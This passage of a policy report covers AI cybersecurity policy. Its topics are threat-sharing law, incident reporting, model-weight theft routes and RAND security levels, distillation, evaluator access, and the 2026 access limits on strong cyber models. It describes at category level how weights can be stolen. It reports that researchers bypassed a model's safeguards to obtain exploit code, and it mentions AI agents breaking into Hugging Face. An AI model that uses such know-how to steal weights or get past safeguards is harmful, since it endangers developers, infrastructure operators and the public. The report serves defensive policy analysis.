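The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 deals with part of this fear. If a bank discovers the internet address from which an attacker is controlling malware, the Act lets it send the address to a power company, a rival bank or the government. Without the Act, the bank's lawyers would have to check whether the monitoring that found the address broke wiretapping rules, whether working with a rival broke competition law, and whether a regulator could use the message against the bank. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists the Act's protections against each of these risks. They cover the monitoring and the sharing but not the security failure that let the attacker in, so the bank's customers could still sue over the breach.

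Congress keeps letting the Act come close to expiry and has let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The current extension ends on 11 December, and 35 industry groups are pressing for a longer one (DiMolfetta, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, 2026). Banks, utilities and others want the protections to last through 2035 and hope to attach them to the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

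Short extensions do some harm even when the Act doesn't lapse, because a company is unlikely to build an automatic system for sharing threat data if its legal protection may expire in three months. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State calls such extensions "counterproductive" in a comment published in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026).

Reuters reported that on 12 November the White House AI task force discussed ways to encourage operators to report vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emil Michael, the task force's vice chair and the Pentagon's technology lead, also described progress on national standards for AI developers' incident reports. EconoTimes notes that the meeting produced no rule or new legal protection. CISA was absent from the task force's project in October, according to *White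 House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

A reporting scheme limited to AI-powered attacks would also be hard to apply, because a water utility usually can't tell whether an intruder used AI. It would make more sense for operators to report every serious attack and for AI developers to search their logs for matching activity. Those logs would not cover attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines.

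### Lighter and broader ways to report

The simplest remedy is to require less information in the first report, which also leaves less for a thief to steal. To protect themselves, other plants need to know which product the intruder attacked, how they got in and what traces to look for, but not the root cause or a description of the victim's defences. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a full report would get in the way of stopping an attack, the law should require only a simple notice, with the details due afterwards or when officials ask. CISA's supplemental reports could work like this if the first form is short.

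A single reporting point would remove the duplication. The electric industry already does this on a small scale, by letting companies use the Energy Department's incident form to report under their industry standard as well. A shared report could also leave one copy to protect instead of the five created by separate reports to five agencies, if the agencies consult it in place and don't each download it. That is one answer to critics who fear that a central store would be a tempting target.

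For AI developers, Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports on unreleased models. A regular schedule saves time and, as METR has argued, removes the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine and anonymise reports, so that a developer that looks hard for problems doesn't suffer for finding them. These ideas suit slow learning about how models behave, but they don't help a plant that is under attack today, and an agency can't easily follow up with the sender of an anonymous report. Periodic reporting also needs minimum standards for assessments, because a developer whose duty to report depends on what its assessments find could otherwise avoid reporting by assessing less.

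*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) goes much further. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. The developer might claim that the model cannot give a person without security training meaningful help in attacking critical infrastructure. Any later event that weakened one of the claims in the case would count as an incident, even if it did no harm. If the developer found someone using the model to plan an attack on an electricity substation, it would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause with access to the model, and then order every relevant developer to improve its security.

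Ortega borrows from nuclear power, aviation and biological research, where near misses already have to be reported. In 2024, for example, an American nuclear operator had to report that a backup containment structure had been out of service for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown was imminent. The same approach would cover the gang that directs a model step by step through a blackout, a case the state laws miss. The attack would have to be reported because it would disprove a claim that the model can't help anyone black out a city.

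The proposal has weaknesses too. Developers would have an incentive to claim as little as possible, so Ortega suggests that the agency review each case and require certain broad claims. The plan covers only models that the public can use, which would leave out an internal test like OpenAI's, though Ortega notes that developers could write the same kind of case for internal use. The agency would also hold detailed accounts of how models could help someone attack the grid, and would have to guard them well. But the 24-hour deadline would apply to a few large companies with security teams on duty around the clock, rather than to 316,000 organisations that include small-town water utilities.

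## How are model weights protected, and which rules work against that protection?

Stolen weights run without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can recall them, so governments have begun to require AI companies to protect their weights. Some of the rules meant to make those companies accountable work against that protection, because they make details of it public or bring more people and organisations close to the weights.

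### What a thief gains, and what stays hard

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study based partly on interviews with 32 experts, names only two things a thief needs besides the weights: computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is little enough information for an engineer to memorize, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

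Computing power is a modest obstacle for a thief who wants to run a single copy of a stolen model. If the weights fill two terabytes and an AI chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, ten chips can just hold the model, so two eight-chip servers would run it. A criminal gang could rent those, though the cloud company might notice. Running hundreds of copies at once, to search every pump controller on the market for flaws, would take hundreds of times the hardware, which a large state has but a gang usually doesn't. The thief also needs engineers who can make the model work on chips and software it may not have been built for.

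Attacking a plant is harder still, because the attacker may need to buy a controller to test an exploit on. A later version of Mythos Preview had a 30% success rate on AISI's simulated industrial network. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success, but at a real plant the first failure might alert the operators. Stolen weights are therefore most dangerous in the hands of a state that already has data centres, hackers and industrial equipment to practise on. States are also the hardest thieves for AI companies to keep out.

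### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND lists 38 routes to the weights, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real computer systems of some kind. The routes fall into nine categories:

- Running unauthorised code (four routes), for example through a flaw that the company hasn't patched.
- Stealing or guessing login details (four), often by tricking an employee.
- Breaking the access control system itself (four), for instance through a backdoor hidden in an encryption product.
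- Going around the main defences (three), such as by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server.
- Attacking AI-specific weak points (five), including flaws in machine-learning software.
- Reaching data or networks by unusual means (three), such as wiretaps or the faint signals that equipment gives off.
- Getting in physically (seven), from planting a small device to an armed break-in or a military takeover.
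- Going through suppliers (three).
- Using people (five), through bribes, extortion or a spy who applies for a job.

Some attacks are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. Strong defenses against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defenses against another, since a spy who works at the company doesn't need to break its encryption.

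RAND also sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Experts rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each class was to succeed with each route in a single operation against an average technology company. Eight routes got the lowest score for amateurs, professional hackers and crime syndicates but a higher one for states. A company that has worried only about criminals may not have considered those eight. The experts agreed fairly well about the weaker attackers but much less about states.

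### What separates SL1 from SL5

Each of RAND's five security levels corresponds to one class of attacker and includes everything from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs, regular updates, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers and encrypted in transit, a watch on all copies, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
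| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people for sensitive actions, expert teams that attack the company's own defences, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
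| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for production use, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

The number of layers increases with the expected capability of the attacker. If each layer has a 10% chance of failing, an intruder gets through two layers 1% of the time and four layers 0.01% of the time. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, which they would not if one administrator held the keys to all four.

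Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory while a program is using it, so even someone who controls the machine can't read the weights. Many of RAND's experts independently called it the best next step, though it wasn't ready for this use in mid-2024.

They disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the servers. The idea relies on the model being much larger than the text it produces. A group of servers that writes 10,000 words a second sends out roughly 60 kilobytes of text a second. If the hardware allows no more than 100 kilobytes a second, customers notice nothing, but a thief would need about 230 days to take two terabytes. Supporters think such limits do little harm to legitimate use. Opponents call them ineffective and costly. The limits could fail if a thief controlled 100 such groups and took a different part of the model from each, which would cut the time to under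 three days.

Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a low limit was unnecessary or impractical. Better software could narrow the disagreement, since a researcher who can use a model only through a restricted program poses much less risk than one who can copy its files.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out a design for SL5 sites that run trained models, which companies could build now with proven technology. Engineers would divide the site into zones and connect them with data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. They would also use mathematical proofs to check the most important components. Because the design limits outside connections, prevents software changes and tightly restricts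 who may enter, RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The sites would not protect a model while the company was training it elsewhere.

A spy may also want the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to these. It identifies 44 routes of attack, again in nine categories, and proposes five matching levels of protection. A good idea is easier to smuggle out than terabytes of weights because it may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. The main defence is therefore compartmentalisation, or splitting up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the top two levels, a company might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on travel and remote work. Researchers would find these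 measures hard to accept, and their work would probably slow down.

### How well protected are today's models?

Developers seldom rate their own security on RAND's scale. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections, introduced in May 2025, to stop criminals and most other attackers outside governments, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That falls between SL2 and SL3, since SL3 has to stop insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework did use RAND's scale, and recommended only SL2 for a model that could give serious help with cyberattacks. Both companies wrote these policies before any model could do what Mythos Preview did in April 2026.

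More recently, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve the security of its weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company evidently thought it could improve its protection before it had a more valuable model to protect. On this evidence, one of the most capable states would have a good chance of stealing model weights if it made the theft a priority.

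### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation lets a competitor copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. The competitor sends the model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. RAND's 38 routes include both distillation and model extraction, in which an attacker uses carefully chosen questions to reconstruct the weights.

Distillation can cost far less than training a frontier model. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost less than $20 per run, and at that price 100,000 records of a model at work would cost less than $2 million. But the copier gets only what the developer allows the model to show. If classifiers block requests to write exploits, the records will contain ordinary programming and few attacks, so the copy will be weaker at hacking than the original, while stolen weights would keep all of the original's ability.

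Distillation also requires different defences. Locked doors and encryption don't stop a paying customer, so developers have to spot suspicious accounts. RAND's SL3 limits how often anyone can query the model with the same credentials, but a copier gets around this by opening thousands of accounts under false names. Each company sees only the part of such a campaign that involves its own service, so Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals for US law, would give developers a channel for reporting distillation to a government agency. These reports would describe accounts and traffic, and would be of little use to someone planning to attack a power grid.

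### What the law requires

The EU imposes the broadest duty. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. A company that signs it must state which attackers its defences should stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, which is roughly the class of attacker that SL3 covers. The company must also keep a register of everywhere it stores the weights, encrypt the weights, restrict access to them and have external testers check its security. The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is weaker than one anybody can download, which is sensible because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it.

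California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a security framework and follow it, but sets no minimum security standard, so a company with mediocre security could comply by describing its practices accurately.

In the United States, military contracts may establish a federal minimum standard for model-weight security. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering theft, insider threats and supply-chain risks, and to include the framework in its contracts. The framework would bind only companies that sell to the Pentagon, but a supplier that keeps one set of weights for all its customers would be protecting the weights they all use. Anthropic's proposals would go further and require every large developer to secure its whole development environment against internal and external threats.

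The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to designate AI as the 17th critical infrastructure sector. Its paper *The Invisible Backbone* argues that AI meets all four of CISA's tests for a new sector, mainly because so many banks, utilities and agencies depend on models from a handful of companies. The tests require that a sector's parts serve a common function, that its disruption would do severe damage, that existing rules fail to manage the risk, and that coordination would help. The sector would include model weights, data centres, chips and the services that deliver models to users.

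*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that designating AI as critical infrastructure would bring federal help, often free, including threat intelligence, security software and support after an attack. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that he expects the government to cover frontier models eventually, perhaps within an existing sector, but he also predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would be in charge. The nonprofit wants CISA to take that role, despite the agency's staff shortage.

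Critical-infrastructure designation would not keep out foreign spies on its own. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure, and concludes that the requirements and resources given to those sectors are not enough to stop state attackers. Designation could also create a new risk. Its supporters complain that nobody has mapped the sector's assets, but a map showing which data centres serve which hospitals and grid operators would greatly help an enemy plan a physical attack. An agency could still do a lot of good without such a map by passing on threat intelligence and helping companies test their defences.

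### Do published descriptions help attackers?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. Security engineers still follow this principle. Departing staff and leaked documents can expose a design, and a company may need years to replace it, whereas it can replace a stolen key in minutes. More people can also check a design that outsiders can read, so someone friendly may find a mistake before an attacker does.

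RAND's SL4, however, requires a company to identify the sensitive details of its weight security and protect them. A company can do this and still publish a description of its security if the description covers the design and leaves out facts that a thief could use directly. Publishing that three people must approve any transfer of weights does little harm, because an attacker still has to corrupt three people. Their names would help an attacker a great deal, as would the guards' timetable, the alarm threshold, or the exact version of the server software. The software version matters more than it did a few years ago because an attacker can now ask a model to search that software for flaws.

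Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code requires companies to publish details of their defences that would help attackers. A developer that redacts its framework under SB 53 must say what kind of material it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years. Companies that sign the EU's Code give the AI Office their complete safety framework, but any summary they publish can omit material whose release would weaken their security.

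A more likely failure is that companies redact too much. A developer with poor security has a strong motive to call every detail sensitive, and then neither the public nor a customer such as a hospital can distinguish it from a careful developer. An official who can read the full text could catch this, but each agency that holds a copy is another place it could be stolen from. Anthropic's proposal is meant to limit the copies by having developers publish a high-level description and give details to a single agency, only on request. Officials could also read the details on the company's premises, a condition that Illinois lets developers set for their auditors.

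No one has publicly traced a theft of model weights to a description that a law required. But these laws are recent, and a state that stole weights would try hard to hide the theft.

### Inspectors, and how much they need to see

Testers and auditors are a harder case. RAND's list of routes to the weights includes access that the organisation has approved and extra copies that are less secure than the original. RAND also notes that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time have leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In early 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a model that Mistral had supplied. In both cases an outsider already had a legitimate copy, so nobody needed to hack the developer.

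Laws and proposals differ widely in how much access they give outsiders. The most demanding is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 and Congress has not passed. As introduced, it would let the Energy Department require a developer to hand over its code, training data and model weights for a testing programme. The EU's AI Act is more cautious, letting the Commission request access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, when the Commission itself evaluates a model.

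Amodei's plan has the most momentum. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for every frontier company to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making this access a legal requirement. Government agencies or testers they license would also have to examine each frontier model, and companies would share sensitive information about serious incidents with evaluators, regulators or both. None of the five principles Stanton lists would require a company to give anyone a copy of its weights.

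A weaker version already exists. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord that calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to check their controls. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people from the evaluator METR now work in its offices on company equipment. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can still require them to redact sensitive findings. Under the older terms, METR staff worked only from a report that Anthropic had written, as in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment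 in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had the right to block that review altogether, but it removed nothing. The evaluators now have more access and independence, and because they use the company's machines, no copy of the weights has to leave the building.

Most tests don't require giving the tester a copy of the model's weights. To find out whether a model can attack a simulated water plant, testers have to send it instructions and watch what it does, preferably with the safeguards off, and a developer can arrange this on its own servers. Some researchers also want to examine a model's internal calculations, for instance to check whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. They can do so through a restricted program of the kind RAND recommends for staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*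 (2026) makes the strongest case for deeper access. Apollo, which tests models itself and wants to become an embedded evaluator, argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It asks to see training, monitoring and company procedures, none of which it could observe from a copy of the weights.

Secret tests are the difficult exception. A government that wants to know whether a model can disable a particular make of grid equipment may not want the developer to see the questions. Either the developer then has to trust the government with the model weights, or the government has to trust the developer with the test, and both are dangerous. The developer could instead load the model, and the government bring the test, at a neutral site built like RAND's SL5 data centres. This might solve the problem, but the site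 would first have to be built.

Embedded evaluators may be a bigger threat to research secrets than to weights. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes people who observe models during training, follow the decisions about how to build them and talk directly to employees. Compartmentalisation is supposed to prevent anyone from seeing that much. An evaluator who understands the whole company can find its blind spots more easily, but is also a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should be able to see. Giving each evaluator one area and letting only a couple of thoroughly vetted people combine the results would be safer, although they might then miss problems that show up only across several areas.

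The number of organisations to secure also matters. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and says the company is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July. RAND's SL3 requires suppliers to be as secure as the company they serve, and evaluators should meet the same standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal for mandatory pre-release testing that assumes a new industry of private assessors. It suggests that, with only about five frontier companies, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Government assessment would also leave fewer organisations to secure, but this would help only if the government's own security was good.

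### How the risk grows with each holder

Extra copies of model weights add risk, as extra copies of vulnerability reports do, but a model's weights are a single secret, so stealing any one copy exposes the whole model.

Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of losing its weights to theft in a given year. A law that requires it to give a copy to an equally secure government agency raises the risk to about 4%. If three private evaluators with a 5% risk each also get copies, the chance that all five holders avoid a theft is 0.98² × 0.95³, or 82%, so the risk of theft rises to about 18%.

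Suppose instead that nobody else gets a copy and twelve evaluators work on the developer's machines. Each has a one-in-5,000 chance per year of stealing the weights or of letting a spy use their access to steal them. The total annual risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.9998¹², or about 2.2%. On these assumptions, the developer could admit around 870 supervised evaluators before the risk matched that of the four extra copies.

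The percentages are invented, and the true ones could be several times higher or lower. Even so, copies would be much more dangerous than supervised visitors unless the visitors were far less trustworthy than assumed here or the other holders were far more secure. A state determined to get the model might also target the least secure holder, which would make copies riskier still.

The example also leaves out the good that evaluators can do. If their findings led the developer to fix weaknesses and cut its own risk from 2% to 1.7%, the total risk with twelve visitors would be about 1.9%, slightly less than with none. Such fixes could not offset the risk from four outside copies, which would add about 16% even if the developer's own security were perfect.

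### A few fortified sites

If each copy of the weights adds risk, keeping very few copies in heavily secured buildings seems safest. RAND's higher levels point in this direction, and SL5 explicitly puts security ahead of keeping the service running. This approach suits a model that nobody depends on from hour to hour, but is much less suitable for a hospital group or grid operator that uses the model every day to spot intruders, because an attacker who can't steal the model may settle for switching it off.

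Such attacks have already started. Johnson reports that Iranian drones have hit Amazon data centres and that Ukrainian drones struck the Russian online retailer Wildberries, disrupting internet services in both cases. Thick walls and data diodes offer little protection against the loss of a power supply or an external network cable.

A few sites are still much better than one. Suppose each site has a 0.5% chance per year of having the weights stolen and is down 2% of the time. Adding a second site roughly doubles the risk of theft, to 1%, but if outages are independent, both sites will be down at once only 0.04% of the time, a fiftyfold improvement. A third site adds about another half a percentage point of theft risk and removes less than 0.04 percentage points of downtime. Outages often have a shared cause, such as a faulty update or an attack on the company's login system, and then extra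 sites running the same software don't help. A utility would be better protected by a second supplier or by tools that work without the model.

None of the European or Californian rules on weights forces companies into a few sites, and the dependence on a handful of providers comes from the market. A future law could increase that dependence by requiring SL4 or SL5 for every strong model, because only the richest companies could afford to comply. A narrower law would do less damage if it required the top levels only for unreleased models and those with their safeguards removed, which few outsiders rely on. Developers could then serve ordinary customers from more places at a lower security level. However, the commercial model would be easier to steal than the newest one, and the developer would have to decide how much hacking ability to leave in the commercial model.

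## Do limits on who may use a strong model leave defenders worse off?

A developer that guards its model's weights well still has to decide who may use the model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, limits on access kept a criminal gang from using it to attack a rural hospital, but also kept the hospital from using it to look for its own weak points. Whether those limits left the hospital better or worse off depends on what the gang could use instead.

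In April the gang had no comparable model. Software makers had patched almost none of the flaws the model had found, so a public release would have let attackers exploit flaws that no hospital could fix. Restricting the model therefore protected even the organisations that were denied access. That benefit shrinks as other models become as capable. Once attackers can download an equally good model, the restriction mostly affects people who follow the rules, many of whom are defenders.

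An operator denied access to a strong model may also lose less than it seems. A water utility runs mostly other companies' software and usually can't change it. If a pump controller has a flaw, the utility depends on a patch from the maker, so it is the maker who needs the strong model. The utility does have to check its own setup: which controllers an outsider can reach, who still has a working password, and whether the office network connects to the pumps. A weaker public model can help with much of that, if it doesn't refuse. So a small utility probably benefits more from its suppliers having access to the strong model than from having access itself.

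### How the companies rationed access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners for the early-access programme of the same name, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Of these partners, JPMorgan Chase was the only bank, and none was a utility or hospital. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

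In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, this time including some in power, water and health care. Many of them maintain software that others depend on. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a town's water utility would affect far fewer, but an attack on the maker of its controllers might affect that many. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, far more than the 200 partners in the project.

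OpenAI argued for wider access. It rejected limiting advanced cyber abilities to "a very small group of approved partners" in a statement quoted by Nextgov/FCW (*OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*, 2026). On 7 May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A source told Axios that the model was roughly on par with Mythos Preview (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). So Anthropic's partners had that level of ability to themselves for about a month. In June, though, Anthropic still expected that many other companies would need six to 12 months to catch up.

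OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised break-in tests. The first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much better at hacking.

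In August, Anthropic widened access by starting to put Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, inside security products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from a user who can steer the model directly. A product that returns only a suggested patch or an alert gives that user much less to misuse. This suits a utility without a security team, because the supplier does the difficult part. Anthropic's own scanning product helps small utilities less, because it checks code that the customer owns and they own very little.

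In October the company opened a three-tier scheme, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

- Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a flaw is real. Individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that test defences by attacking them with permission. It allows up to 75 users.
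- Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move to this tier.

### The June export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for everyone, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and was for Glasswing partners. Three days later, a US government directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that every customer would lose access to both. Its older models stayed available.

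Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the controls by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

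Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many of them found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, the limits took away defenders' strongest tools while denying attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. But the test doesn't settle Lutnick's broader worry, because a foreign intelligence service might find uses for Fable 5 that the Amazon report didn't cover.

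On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the controls on Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, put the number at more than 100. Nordqvist (2026), in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*, reports that they included many Fortune 500 firms and that the administration did not publicly explain how it chose them. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

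One drawback for users remained after the ban ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a Fable 5 user's request, an older model answers instead.

The government also reportedly asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at first. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the policy volatile and argues that shutting out allies weakens the cooperation needed in a shared crisis. If a grid company had built its intrusion monitoring around Fable 5, it would have needed a replacement that Friday evening.

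### Small utilities, rural hospitals and foreign operators

The first Glasswing partners were mostly large technology companies, which supports former CISA official David Mussington's complaint that small utilities had been left out. The June expansion brought in the water and power sectors but favoured organisations whose failure would affect very large numbers of people.

Small operators got more help later in the year, usually through separate programmes. In one, Anthropic offers state and local governments up to $15 million in credits. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that a smaller government can get up to $100,000, and that places may also be available for large local bodies such as water and power districts. The full $15 million would cover 150 smaller governments at that maximum. The credits are for public models, not Mythos, but they are still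 useful. Anthropic told StateScoop that one state's security team had found more than 40 vulnerabilities in its systems within hours.

OpenAI went further in September with Daybreak for America. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) lists local governments, water systems, electricity providers and regional banks among those the program will serve. The company put $1 billion behind the wider effort, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. It also started a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center to give water-system and public-sector defenders training and hands-on help. According to OpenAI, the center's members include utilities and public hospitals. The company did not disclose how many organisations would take part in the pilot at first.

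Hands-on help may matter more than access to the model. A utility with no security staff could get Defense Access from Anthropic, whose published criteria set no minimum size. But someone has to apply, meet the account security rules, and judge whether the model's findings are real. From 15 December, the rules will also require login methods that resist phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords).

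Foreign operators did worse, at least until July. ComplexDiscovery reports that the June expansion of Glasswing included organisations in countries including Germany, India and Japan. Ten days later the export controls barred them from Mythos 5, and every organisation on the first approved list was American. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days.

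Foreigners could evidently apply for Defense Access by October, since Anthropic accepts national identity cards, which the United States doesn't issue. OpenAI began its September programme in the United States and said it would extend it to partner countries within weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*. But if a German grid company applies for Specialized Access to test its own network, the US government takes part in reviewing the application.

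### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump's order of 2 June, the same one that created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, was meant to put early access on a regular footing. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can then:

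1. Ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered.
2. Give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. Work with the government to choose the partners that will get early access, partly to strengthen critical infrastructure.

So the 30 days of access are for the government alone. A utility or controller maker would get the model afterwards, as a trusted partner, and the order sets no length for that second period. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference between the draft and the order.

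The order's text in the Federal Register makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but doesn't define any of them. The limits on use could matter most, because the NSA, whose director sets the threshold, also attacks foreign networks. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos against adversaries. A month with an unreleased model could give such an agency a supply of flaws that nobody else had found.

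If a benchmark is secret, developers can't train a model to score just below the threshold, but outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to rival companies. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the government could widen or narrow its reviews without public notice.

The early-access section also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law, which the disclaimer doesn't cover. TechTarget questions whether the scheme will be voluntary in practice for companies that want government contracts. After June, developers also have reason to fear what might happen if they decline to take part.

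The order gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance to "facilitate access" to security tools for local operators, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tools include covered models "where appropriate". The order provides no new money and sets no target for how many operators should get access.

Some of the order's measures are in place. Gold Eagle opened in July, and Anthropic has promised designated agencies early access to its models and their safeguards, along with staff to help test them. The government's role in reviewing Specialized Access resembles the joint selection of partners described in the order. The benchmark is classified, so it is harder for outsiders to judge. The most visible help for small operators has come from the companies, while cancelled federal funding and programmes have left gaps in local cyber defence, according to StateScoop.

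### Leaks and unauthorised use

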